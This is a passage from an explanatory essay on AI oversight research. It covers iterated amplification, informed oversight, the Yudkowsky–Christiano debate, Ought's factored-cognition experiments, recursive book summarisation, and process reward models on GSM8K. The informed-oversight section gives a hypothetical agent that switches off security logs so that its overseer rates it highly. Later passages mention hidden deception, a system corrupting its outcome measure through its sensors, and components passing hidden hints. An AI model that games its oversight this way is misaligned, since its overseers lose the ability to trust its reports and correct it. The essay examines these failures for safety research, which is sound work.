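| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after *k* shuffles? | Halve *k* and ask twice | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined through others? | Ask for the values of the two variables in its definition | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing this point? | Ask for a point nearer the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
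| Shortest path | How far is it from one point to another? | Ask for the first stop on the way, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do all entries matching a pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |

The permutation puzzle is small enough to do by hand. A permutation σ sends each of a set of numbers to another, for example:

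| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ(x) | 4 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Write σ^k(x) for the result of applying σ to x, *k* times over. H uses two rules:

σ^{2k}(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

σ^{2k+1}(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))

H needs σ^5 to find σ^11(1), and needs σ^2 to find σ^5. The rows below are in the order in which X can learn them.

| Question | What H does | H's answer |
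|---|---|---|
| σ^2(1) | Looks up σ(1) = 4, then σ(4) = 2 | 2 |
| σ^5(1) | Asks X for σ^2(1) = 2 and σ^2(2) = 5, then looks up σ(5) = 8 | 8 |
| σ^11(1) | Asks X for σ^5(1) = 8 and σ^5(8) = 2, then looks up σ(2) = 7 | 7 |

H can do the first row without help. Once X has learned to answer those questions directly, H can use it for exponents from 4 to 7, then 8 to 15, and so on up to 63. Following H's rule all the way down saves no work, since an exponent of 63 still needs 63 look-ups. The gain comes from training X to answer each level directly.

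To call H less often, Christiano and colleagues trained another model, H′, to predict H's decisions. Four processes ran in parallel. H answered some questions with X's help, and the system recorded every decision. H′ learned from those records. H′ answered many more questions with X's help, and X learned from the resulting question-answer pairs. The puzzles grew from 8 elements to 64, getting harder whenever X predicted at least 85% of the answers correctly.

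For comparison, the team trained the same kind of model on the correct answers, using supervised learning. Amplification solved the same puzzles with modestly more training steps and about twice the computation per question. Supervised learning used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used only the thousands of decisions in the table. If a paid expert had to supply the data, the decisions would be far cheaper than the answers.

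That saving depends on how simple the rules are, and Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need much more data. Also, a program could compute the correct answers to the puzzles, which made the comparison possible but amplification unnecessary. The experiments do show that the cycle can be stable. A learner that starts by answering at random, and whose target changes as it learns, can still reach correct answers it was never shown. The experiments give no evidence that people can split up real problems, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

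### Where the steps went

Christiano's 2014 proposal was mostly about how to rate actions. By 2018 the rater itself had to be built, and the main design questions were how H should split a task, how many copies of the agent to consult, and which questions to train on. The training questions have to include all the sub-questions that H will ask, or the copies will be no use.

Iterated amplification split a task into steps, as process supervision does, but the steps were the overseer's rather than the agent's. H's separate decisions trained only H′, while X was trained on questions and final answers, without the steps in between. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage, because splitting a problem can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole, and X is free to find a completely different route. A person inspecting X would therefore have no sequence of approved steps to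 check, whereas a process reward model scores steps that the policy itself writes.

### Do small errors compound?

Each round of training builds on the last, so errors could accumulate. In the permutation puzzle, X was always less accurate than the system it was copying. At each depth, that system was slightly less accurate than X was at the depth below, because it needed several correct answers from X to produce one of its own.

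In a simple model of how these errors build up, X introduces a new error on 1% of questions, and every answer relies on two answers from the depth below. X is then right 99% of the time on exponents of 2 and 3. For exponents from 32 to 63, four depths further on, 31 answers all have to be right, so accuracy falls to about 73%. With a 0.1% error rate, accuracy on those exponents would still be about 97%.

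H can also catch some mistakes. In the shortest-path puzzle, H checks whether X's first stop is really next to the starting point, and returns a question mark if it isn't. It also compares two candidate first stops and keeps the one closer to the goal. A well-designed split can therefore repair errors as well as multiply them, but only when answers are easy to check, as they are in a network of 64 points and may not be for a transport plan.

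Christiano is more concerned about agents having the wrong aims than about their giving wrong answers. In a 2021 interview with the AI safety podcast AXRP, he described his goal as intent alignment, meaning that an AI system is trying to do what its user wants, even if it sometimes fails. His argument works like a proof by induction. If A_n is trying to help, then so is H assisted by copies of A_n, and if distillation preserves that aim, A_{n+1} is trying to help too. Wrong answers make the agents less useful but don't break the induction.

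If even one round produced a misaligned agent, the result would be much worse than a wrong answer, because H would then depend on advisers with other aims. Christiano defended the scheme by arguing that each new agent is only slightly more capable than the overseer that trains it, so nobody has to control a vastly smarter system in one step. A commenter guessed Yudkowsky would reply that any learner able to manage even the first round would already be powerful enough to develop aims of its own.

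### Informed oversight

Giving H a staff makes H more capable, but it doesn't guarantee that H can tell what the new agent is doing. Christiano called this problem *informed oversight*, and Arbital's *Informed oversight* formalises it. A strong agent B wants a weaker agent A to do as well as possible on B's utility function, U. A produces an action *y* and receives B's estimate of U(y) as its reward, B(y). If the estimate is "efficient" relative to A, meaning that A can't predict which way it will be wrong, A does best on U by maximising B(y). If A can predict B's errors, it can earn more reward by exploiting them.

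Suppose an agent defends a computer network, and its overseer gives a high rating when there seems to have been no attack. Closing a security hole works 95% of the time, and any remaining attack shows up in the logs. If the agent switches off the logs instead, the attack succeeds 80% of the time, but the overseer never finds out.

| Action | Chance that no attack succeeds | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|
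| Close the hole | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Switch off the logs | 0.2 | 1 |

The agent knows that the second rating is 0.8 too high, so it switches off the logs. As with the copied novel, the overseer's intelligence doesn't help, because the agent knows something the overseer doesn't.

Amplification offers a partial remedy, since the overseer contains copies of an earlier version of the agent and can ask them what they know. Christiano also wanted the overseer to have some insight into the agent's internal computation, for instance by having the agent share part of its network with a model that generates explanations. Hubinger proposes that the amplified overseer inspect each new agent for signs of deception before using it as an assistant. He cautions that the inspection may miss deception, because the new agent may have compressed what its teachers did and become stronger than them, and because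 hiding deception may be easier than finding it.

Imitation avoids the simplest form of the problem, because the agent gains nothing from persuading H that its answer is good. But an agent that copies imperfectly can still differ from H in ways that H doesn't notice. Yudkowsky built much of his critique on this point.

### Yudkowsky's critique

In March 2018 Yudkowsky wrote a long critique of the scheme, and Christiano answered it point by point. Yudkowsky first argued that a system made of aligned parts may not itself be aligned. He compared such a system to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in the language by following written rules. The room's replies don't reflect the man's taste in food, because he doesn't know when he is ordering dinner. In Yudkowsky's view, well-meaning people who each handle a fragment of a calculation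 similarly can't steer a result that none of them understands.

He asked how agents that live for one day, barely long enough for them to learn algebra, could together invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses how the slope of the error changes. He thought they would either never invent it or be operating a machine whose purpose they could not see. He doubted that a system of people with an IQ of 90 and one day each would ever invent the wheel.

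Christiano replied that he wasn't relying on the claim about aligned parts. In his view, misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't optimise for anything harmful, combine them in ways that don't add harmful optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents could together implement a harmful search, and that amplification would fail if they needed such a search to become more capable.

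Yudkowsky liked the use of imitation because an exact copy of a trustworthy person would have only that person's properties. Other programs might do unwanted things that are hard to test for. For example, it is much easier to test that a program solves a Rubik's cube than that it doesn't also send out phone signals through the computer's memory. But he considered exact imitation harder than superior performance. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator and still can't imitate one without pencil and paper. So a system able to copy people exactly would already be very powerful, and someone would have to make it safe before the scheme could begin. A system that copied them loosely might have almost any fault that people fail to detect.

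Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible and said his approach didn't depend on it. He was counting on informed oversight to spot harmful side effects, and on separate techniques to stop agents from failing badly in rare situations. If either turned out to be impossible, he would largely accept that the approach was doomed. This was a large concession, because both were unsolved research problems in 2018, but he argued that rival approaches to AI safety would run into the same difficulties.

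They also disagreed about how much computation the plan would need. As Yudkowsky understood it, an earlier version trained a million predictors so that at least one would be honest, and compared them to identify the dishonest ones. Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable and thought even a tenfold one would be nearly fatal. He had since become pessimistic about training a million predictors and more hopeful about inspecting what a model computes.

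Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme needed an aligned superintelligence before it could produce one, though he still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. Christiano thought much of the dispute was about whether difficult thinking can be broken into small pieces, and suggested testing simple tasks on which they expected different results. The 2018 puzzles couldn't answer this question, because the rules for splitting them were known in advance. Ought studied the question with human participants.

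## Factored cognition and the naming of process supervision

Iterated amplification assumes that people can split a large problem into parts, and that someone who sees only one part can do it well. In 2018 Ought began to test this assumption with human participants, under the name *factored cognition*.

Ought's project overview, *Factored Cognition*, uses the term "factored cognition" for any mechanism that breaks sophisticated learning and reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. In December 2018, Ought's *Progress update* described these tasks as mostly context-free pieces that people "who don't know the big picture" can supervise. Ought was writing about people supervising pieces of reasoning more than three years before it wrote about process-based systems.

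### Fifteen minutes and a hundred assistants

Ought explains the idea with a thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question about an unfamiliar field of physics, which isn't long enough to learn the field. But they can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes by its own clock, but its reply arrives at once. Each copy can delegate to 100 more copies in the same way, and so on. Without a limit on the number of levels, this is close to HCH.

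One level of assistants brings the total to about 25 hours of thinking, two levels to about 2,500 hours, and three levels to about 250,000 hours. That last figure is more than a century of full-time work. But the person at the top still has only 15 minutes, or nine seconds for each of 100 replies. This work is useful only if people at every level ask good sub-questions and get back short answers they can rely on.

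Ought wanted to know what such a tree could do because models learn from examples, and the only concrete way Ought knew to get examples of thinking was to record people taking explicit actions in narrow contexts. A model could learn to imitate those actions, and a system could apply the model repeatedly. It's also much easier to record what thousands of people do in ten minutes than what they do in ten years.

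Most teamwork doesn't test this idea, because everyone on the team knows what the project is. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, a write-up of Ought's first large experiment, defines a *self-contained* sub-task as one that a person can solve without knowing the broader task. For example, a person should be able to solve a self-contained sub-task of a hard physics problem without having seen the problem or knowing that it concerns physics.

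One reader of that write-up pointed out that these experiments test capability. If people can't solve hard problems this way, developers will probably build AI systems by some other method, even if amplification is safe. Success would not show whether a system trained on people's work would still be trying to help.

### Passing a program from hand to hand

Ought began by building software for splitting up questions, including a web app called Mosaic and a command-line program called Patchwork. Ought's *Progress update* (July 2018) said that serious testing hadn't started.

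The relay experiment ran from September to November. Each player spent ten minutes on a programming puzzle, then passed their code and notes to a new player who had seen none of the earlier work. The groups solved some of the puzzles, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

One player recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried, with no clear next step. Reading such a document sometimes took the whole ten minutes. The player made the most progress when someone had already defined a self-contained job. One puzzle, for example, needed fast code to check whether a number is prime, which a newcomer could write in ten minutes without understanding the puzzle.

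An organiser said the experiment hadn't been very informative about the larger question, because the difficulty could have come from the puzzles, the teams or the software. The relay also didn't let players ask a question and use the answer, which the thought experiment depends on. A player could leave a job for the next person, but their own ten minutes were over before an answer could come back.

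### Judging arguments one step at a time

Ought's next published experiment divided up a different kind of work: checking an argument that somebody else had made. According to *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, the aim was to learn whether amplification, debate and related approaches were viable, and the experiments involved no machine learning. (In *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, who usually sees the whole exchange.)

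Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues at Ought reported the results in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. Some claims were meant to be true and others false, and the expert had to be at least 90% sure which. The expert then built a small tree of evidence, with sub-claims supporting the main claim and quotations from the review supporting each sub-claim. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step.

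The judges hadn't read the review, and each judged one step without seeing the other steps. For the top step, they estimated how likely the main claim would be if all the sub-claims were true. For a lower step, they estimated how likely a sub-claim was, given the quotations. Ought accepted the main claim only if the judges found every step likely to be valid.

The analysis covered 49 trees and 2,722 judgements. At least four people judged each step, and they often disagreed, so Ought combined their judgements by taking a chosen percentile and accepting the step if it was above a threshold. The 50th percentile is the median judgement, and the 1st is roughly the most sceptical one. The table gives the results for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision (the share of accepted claims that were true) above 80%.

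| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim only | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 100% | 55% |
| Main claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 82% | 65% |
| Main claim, sub-claims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 91% | 69% |

People who saw only the main claim were guessing, and their median answer was 50% for both true and false claims. Evidence helped, but 69% accuracy is a modest result because rejecting every claim would have been right about half the time. The two versions with evidence differ by one or two claims, and Ought says the data don't show whether the extra level of sub-claims made any difference.

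Ought also chose the settings after seeing the data. With three other settings for the deepest trees, accuracy was 67%, 59% and 55%. The deepest version did best when a single very sceptical judge was enough to reject an argument, which suggests that most judges were too trusting. On average, judges rated most steps as more likely true than not, even when the claim was false.

For eight of the nine false claims that Ought examined closely, the judges failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", by which the critic meant immature adults. The review made their age clear, but only through details scattered over several paragraphs, so no rebuttal quotation within the 200-character limit could have corrected the impression.

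The experiment shows that people can catch some bad arguments by checking steps they see in isolation. It doesn't show that people who see only part of a review can construct an argument, because each tree came from an expert who had read the whole review. Those experts worked at Ought and had instructions to choose claims that suited trees of this size. Ought described the study as exploratory and listed these flaws itself. It hoped that people with no knowledge of a field could eventually spot-check complex arguments by experts in it.

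### Summarising a book through its parts

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to training a language model. Judging a summary of a novel is expensive because the judge normally has to read the novel first. The OpenAI team estimated that collecting feedback this way would cost more than 50 times as much per data point as its own method.

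A fixed algorithm first cut each book into short passages, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 summarised each one. The system then joined several summaries, the model summarised the combined text, and the process repeated until one summary covered the book. If each summary is a tenth as long as its source, a book of 100,000 words shrinks to 10,000 words, then 1,000, then 100.

People wrote summaries for the model to imitate, and they also compared pairs of the model's own summaries and chose the better one. The team trained a reward model on those choices and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. Comparing two summaries took a third as long as writing one. After about 10,000 examples, more comparisons also improved the model more than more written summaries did.

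A person judging a summary looked only at the text the model had been given for that task, which high in the tree was a set of lower summaries rather than the book. In training, each summary was its own episode, and no reward passed from one summary to another. A summary of chapter three therefore received no extra reward if the summary of the whole book turned out well, just as a recommendation by the hospital's adviser receives none from later ratings when γ = 0. Within a single summary, people rated the finished text, not the sentences as the model wrote them. The method thus supervised the process of summarising a book and the outcome of summarising each passage.

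The team tested the model on the 40 most popular books of 2020, which it hadn't seen in training. Two people read each book and each wrote a summary, then rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes received the same scores. On average the model's summaries were still significantly worse than the human ones, and they often read like a list of events.

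Raters also scored whole-book summaries lower than any of the individual tasks, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors building up from level to level. Amplification carries the same risk. A person who compares a summary with the summaries below it can't see a mistake that is already in them.

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal, but the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. Some themes may get lost even if every summary is good. For example, resentment can build slowly through details that are each too small for a chapter summary. Wu and colleagues accept that splitting the task may be a fundamental limitation, and that nobody knows which kinds of task suit this approach.

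The book summaries depart from strict factored cognition in that the model also saw as many of the earlier summaries as would fit, because later passages made too little sense alone. As in the 2018 puzzles, nobody had to work out how to split the task.

Christiano and colleagues had distilled the tree into a single agent that answered directly. Wu and colleagues didn't attempt this, so the intermediate summaries remained available. A reader who doubts a statement in the final summary can trace it down the tree to the original passage. This makes the book summariser closer than the 2018 agent to later process supervision, in which a person judges the steps the system actually takes.

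### The objection from ordinary offices

Of these three tests, only the relay required people who lacked the full context to divide the problem themselves, and it was the least successful. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, focused on this difficulty in a 2022 attack on problem factorisation, the strategy of splitting up hard problems. He called the piece an uncharitable rant, meant to convey his intuitions rather than his considered view.

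Wentworth thought that people's experience at work was already enough to settle the question. HCH reminded him of an infinitely large bureaucracy. Supporters of HCH reply that everyone in it is trying to help, but in his experience most real bureaucrats are too. Their organisations perform badly because it's hard to coordinate people and to define exactly what one group should hand to another. For example, a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer who knows contract law will usually write a worse contract together than an owner who is also a lawyer.

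An engineer agreed in a comment. He thought ten people could design a better device than one, but only by explaining things to each other until they all understood most of the device. The best fix for a problem with a laser might be to change the software, and nobody would see that if each person knew only one part. He expected a hundred people, each with a tenth of the time, to fail completely.

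Wentworth cited the relay as further evidence. A participant had told him that the shared document was mostly useless, and that one person would usually end up ignoring it and solving the puzzle alone. He also described how a large tree could go wrong without any bad intentions. Someone far down might ignore their question and send up an urgent, persuasive message for the person at the top. People pass on the messages they find most convincing, so in a very large tree the ones that reach the top may be those that spread best, whether or not they are true.

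He accepted that factories and markets divide some problems very well. But a safety strategy built on factorisation has to split nearly every problem, including all the sub-problems, and a single one that people can't split could ruin the result.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that human organisations are a poor guide to systems made of copies of one model:

- Typical employees don't share their organisation's goals, while developers would train each copy to do its task and nothing else.
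- People can design one elaborate way of working together and train the model in it once, whereas an organisation has to train every employee.
- If each agent consults two others, a hundred rounds of amplification would approximate an organisation of 2^100 members, which could use methods that no human organisation can.

Wentworth found the second point persuasive and said that testing such methods with people should then be a high priority. He rejected the third because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

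Shah had also predicted the relay's difficulties. He expected groups to need more than 50 times as long as a single person on one of the harder puzzles, or about 1,500 players with ten minutes each. He thought people would do much better with a method they had agreed on in advance. Another defender said that Ought deliberately picked very hard tests, where a success would support a case for safety but a failure wouldn't rule out factored cognition.

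That is a reasonable defence of the research, but it means the experiments couldn't have produced a clear negative result. If all the differences Shah lists favour AI systems, success with people would carry over to AI systems, but failure with people would be only weak evidence that AI systems would fail too. Wentworth's evidence is stronger against the general claim that any cognitive task can be split than against particular uses of splitting. Book summaries produced this way, for instance, missed the subtler themes but were sometimes as good as a person's.

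### Two definitions

By the time Wentworth wrote, Ought had given the idea a broader formulation. In April 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun published Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which says that it contains almost no new ideas and credits most of them to Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. Its definitions are:

- A *process-based* system rests on "human-understandable task decompositions, with direct supervision of reasoning steps".
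- An *outcome-based* system learns from judgements of its final results through *end-to-end* training, which adjusts every part of the system together to improve those results.

The first definition requires both decomposition and direct judgement of steps, and a system can meet one requirement without the other. The decomposition comes from factored cognition. The direct judgement of steps is older, since Hugh, the overseer in the 2014 proposal, already rated single actions. Hugh didn't require Arthur's actions to form a plan that people could follow. Ought requires the steps to form such a plan because a person can only judge whether a step is right if they know what it is for.

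MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level without being told the rules, shows why separate parts aren't enough. It has one network that represents the current position, another that predicts how the position will change and a third that suggests moves. DeepMind trained all three together to win, so the second network only has to be useful to the other two. It need not represent anything a person would recognise as the game, even though it looks like a model of it.

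Stuhlmüller and Byun treat the two definitions as ends of a spectrum and expect most real systems to fall somewhere between them. A system that answers questions by searching the web could take three forms:

| Type | How developers train it |
|---|---|
| Outcome-based | They train one network to turn questions into answers, and adjust everything according to whether the answers are good. |
| In between | They keep the separate stages, but let the system learn whatever search queries lead to highly rated final answers. |
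| Process-based | They train one network to write search queries, another to pick out relevant extracts and another to summarise them, each on human examples or feedback for that stage. |

The middle row describes OpenAI's WebGPT. Anyone can read its search queries, but it may phrase them in ways nobody would approve of, as long as the final answers get good ratings.

The process-based version requires breaking the task down, which Ought calls the fundamental problem in building such systems. The designer can do this in advance, as Wu and colleagues did, or the system can do it as it goes, in which case people can also supervise how it splits the task.

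### Why supervise the process?

Ought gives two arguments, one about usefulness and one about safety. The first is that many important tasks have no outcomes to learn from. A developer can measure within minutes whether a video kept someone watching, but would have to wait decades to check a forecast of a vaccine's long-term effects. Training on outcomes will therefore make AI systems good at holding attention and persuading people well before it makes them good at policy or long-range planning. Ought wants AI to improve at policy and planning at least as fast.

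People already trust reasoning about things they can't check directly. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they followed a well-understood plan made of well-understood parts. Archaeologists date the earliest stone tools by the sediment layer around them, and date that layer by the direction of the Earth's magnetic field recorded in its iron minerals.

Ought's example was a review of medical research. Someone who wants to know whether to take iron supplements can define the question, search for studies, discard those that are badly designed or about people unlike them, and summarise the rest. A person can check each step without waiting to see what the supplements do. Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote the post as background to Ought's decision to build Elicit, its AI research assistant.

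As Ought acknowledges, this argument depends on factored cognition, the assumption that people can reliably reduce long tasks to short ones. The experiments only partly support that assumption. Someone can check whether a study was randomised by reading a few lines, which is a small task like the relay player's job of writing a test for prime numbers. But judging whether a policy is wise may depend on widely scattered details, like the ages of the activists in the film review.

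The second argument is that a system can't game an outcome measure that nobody uses to train it. Developers can't write down an objective such as "don't cause side effects we would dislike if we understood them", so they train on a measure of whether things seem good. A capable enough system will eventually find it easier to corrupt the measure, for instance by interfering with the sensors, than to do what people want. Ought calls process supervision "safety by construction".

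That phrase overstates what the supervision alone can do, because a system can also game a person's ratings of its steps. An agent can write steps that only look convincing, and the judges of the film-review arguments often missed omissions. Ought's fuller argument depends on a stronger condition, that people understand the role of each component and have good reasons to think it fills that role well. Even then, Ought says only that "we may be able to avoid" this kind of failure.

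Training sets a neural network's internal connections to whatever makes the whole network work, so at that level the network is always partly outcome-based. Ought proposes giving each network a small job, with little hidden computation between the steps a person can inspect. A network with a small job has less room for knowledge that its overseers can't see than one that does everything.

### The pull of end-to-end training

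Stuhlmüller and Byun doubted that process-based systems would win by default. A developer can nearly always raise the overall score of a well-designed process-based system by adjusting all its parts together, but the parts then gradually stop doing the jobs they were designed for. The network that picks extracts might start to pass hidden hints to the summariser, and nobody could then judge it separately.

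Early systems for recognising images and processing language had separate, hand-designed stages. Systems trained end-to-end replaced them because they worked much better. Ought also thought that DeepMind and OpenAI were better equipped to train on outcomes than to collect feedback on steps, and that their researchers tended to prefer training on outcomes even where it worked worse.

Both process-based and outcome-based systems could be what Ought calls *attractors*, meaning they are hard to leave once established. In a process-based system, one part might propose an adjustment that raises the overall score but blurs the roles of the parts, and another part whose job is to evaluate proposals would reject it. Ought concedes that this mechanism is much weaker than the pull towards outcomes, because it protects only the system that has it and assumes a clear line between parts with a role and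 parts without one.

One reader asked why the people running such a system would include this rule, given how strongly they would want the higher score. He thought cost was a more likely protection. A company building a robot arm could train one network to go straight from camera images to movements, but it would be cheaper to buy a general vision network and connect it to a general movement network, because many customers share the cost of training. The parts would then stay separate.

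Another reader doubted the safety argument. He thought he could predict the behaviour of a system trained for a known outcome better than that of an equally capable program with thousands of hand-written lines. If so, people should spend their limited time on specifying outcomes well. The strength of this objection depends on whether developers can specify the outcome, and Ought thinks they can't for the tasks that matter most.

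In 2022 Ought considered it undecided whether process-based or outcome-based systems would become dominant. It thought AI would probably go well if most systems were largely process-based by the time AI transformed the economy, even with a little outcome training mixed in. It also expected researchers to shift toward process-based systems if feedback on process produced impressive results. That November, Uesato and colleagues tested such feedback on school maths problems, whose answers developers can check.

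## Reward models trained on human labels for each reasoning step

Reward models had already made language models better at school maths before DeepMind tested step-by-step feedback in 2022, but those reward models were trained only on final answers. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) and called their reward models *verifiers*. DeepMind's team used the same problems and the same kind of reward model.

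### Verifiers that learn from final answers

OpenAI paid people to write GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems that take between two and eight steps of arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and the task is to work out how many each of 16 people gets. A bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every problem, but GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, often failed. It had no way to go back and correct a mistake. A version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out its working and 5.2% when it had to give the answer straight away.

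Cobbe and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3 on human-written solutions and had it write 100 solutions to each training problem. They compared each final answer with the answer key and trained a second copy, the verifier, to predict whether a solution's answer would match. For a new problem, the first copy wrote 100 solutions and the verifier selected one. With a verifier, the 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one.

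The verifier gave a score after every token (a word or part of a word). Every token in a solution had the same label in training, so the verifier acted as a *value function*, the reinforcement learning term for an estimate of eventual success at each point. A verifier that scored only finished solutions learned faster at first but ended up performing worse. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that scoring every token made the verifier more likely to judge the reasoning instead of memorising answers.

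Some solutions reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and the verifier's training labels counted them as correct. Cobbe and colleagues called these *false positives*. In one of their hand-picked examples, the verifier still gave a false positive a low score. DeepMind later measured how common false positives were.

Other results suggested that the verifier may have relied on coarse cues. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Accuracy also rose with the number of candidate solutions up to 400 and then fell, which Cobbe and colleagues attributed to the growing risk of finding a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

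### What each label records

Suppose a solution has steps x_1, …, x_T, and y_t is the training label on step x_t. For an outcome-supervised reward model (ORM), every step gets the same label:

y_t = 1 if the final answer matches the key, otherwise 0

For the process reward model (PRM) that Uesato and colleagues trained, people supplied the labels:

y_t = 1 if no step up to and including x_t contains a major mistake, otherwise 0

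The annotators marked only the first major mistake. A major mistake was either a false statement or a step that would have to be undone to reach the right solution.

To train the process reward model (PRM) in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, OpenAI had people label each step of a solution as positive, neutral or negative, stopping after the first negative step.

The pen example from the first section shows the difference. A pack of three costs £2, and a customer buys twelve pens with a £20 note. The correct change is £12. Each solution below contains one mistake, in the middle step.

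| Step | ORM | DeepMind's PRM | OpenAI's PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Solution A:* Twelve pens make four packs | 1 | 1 | positive |
| Twelve minus four is eight, so they cost £8 | 1 | 0 | negative |
| £20 minus £8 leaves £12 | 1 | 0 | no label |
| *Solution B:* Twelve pens make four packs | 0 | 1 | positive |
| Four packs at £2 cost £6 | 0 | 0 | negative |
| £20 minus £6 leaves £14 | 0 | 0 | no label |

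The two solutions begin with the same sentence, but the outcome rule gives it opposite labels. An outcome reward model (ORM) has to learn from many such examples that the sentence is harmless. The step labels already mark it as harmless, and they also identify the nonsense in solution A.

To choose between whole solutions, a system has to turn the step scores into one number. OpenAI's team multiplied them:

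S(x) = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_T

Here p_t is the PRM's estimated probability that step *t* is correct. Because the labellers stopped at the first mistake, p_t estimates the chance that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are. The product of these values estimates the probability that the whole solution is correct. Scores of 0.98, 0.30 and 0.90 give about 0.26, so one doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score. Multiplying also favours short solutions, since four steps at 0.97 each give 0.89 and ten give 0.74.

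DeepMind's PRM doesn't need its step scores multiplied together, because the score after the last step already covers all the earlier steps. Uesato and colleagues used the reward model's scores in a weighted vote, adding up the scores of solutions that gave the same answer. If three solutions give £12 with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and one gives £14 with a score of 0.9, £12 wins by 1.2 to 0.9. The system then returns the £12 solution that scored 0.5, whereas choosing the top-scoring solution would have returned £14. On GSM8K, the vote reduced wrong answers by about one percentage point compared with choosing the top-scoring solution.

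### DeepMind's experiment on school maths

The DeepMind team trained a language model with 70 billion parameters to solve GSM8K problems in two main ways. For process supervision, the model learned to imitate human-written solutions step by step. For outcome supervision, it began with five worked examples in its prompt and wrote 96 solutions to each training problem. The team trained the model on the solutions with the right answer, then repeated the cycle. Outcome supervision needs only the answer to each problem, which is one to four tokens of human input instead of hundreds.

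To find annotators who could follow the maths, the team behind the PRM tested 91 candidates. The 21 who passed had found the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions. Each annotator saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's attempt. The team collected labels only on problems where the model's majority answer was wrong, and later dropped the work of four annotators who often disagreed with the others. That left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. The team had also asked annotators to rewrite the mistaken step, but stopped because it was hard to specify what counted as a good correction.

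Uesato and colleagues measured two kinds of error. *Final-answer error* is the share of problems answered incorrectly. *Trace error* is the share of solutions with the right answer that contain at least one wrong step. They kept the two separate because bad working behind a right answer is much harder to spot than a wrong answer, which anyone with an answer key can throw out.

| Training of the policy | Choice among 96 solutions | Trace error (range) | Final-answer error |
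|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome: own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) | 23.5% |
| Process: human-written solutions | Majority vote | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) | 22.3% |
| Outcome | ORM | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) | 16.6% |
| Process | ORM | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) | 14.8% |
| Process | PRM | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) | 14.1% |
| Five examples, then rewards from an ORM | ORM | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) | 13.8% |
| Process, then rewards from an ORM | ORM | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) | 12.7% |
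| Process, then rewards from a PRM | PRM | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) | 12.9% |

In the first two rows, the methods are almost level on final answers, but the outcome-trained model's reasoning is bad much more often. Uesato and colleagues give one example, chosen for how bad its reasoning is. The problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice on each outing. The model correctly calculated six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two to get 12, the right answer.

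The ranges in the table are wide because the two people who judged each solution often disagreed. The lower figure counts a solution as flawed only if both found a mistake, and the upper figure counts it if either did. The outcome-trained model does worse on both, with lower figures of 7.9% against 4.8% and upper figures of 31.7% against 18.0%. But the team rated only 200 solutions per model, so the gap between the lower figures is about six solutions and could be chance. The gap between the upper figures is about 27 solutions, which is harder to attribute to chance.

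Raters found it harder to judge solutions that reached the right answer. On the training data, they agreed on the first mistake 92% of the time. They agreed 87% of the time on whether a solution with the right answer had any flaw, but most of those solutions were fine, so two raters would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for this, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.915 for the first judgment and 0.34 for the second. Solutions with wrong answers usually contain a clear mistake, while slips in solutions with right answers are often debatable. In one solution that the team would have passed, an annotator marked a blank line as a mistake.

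### The ORM that learned to judge steps

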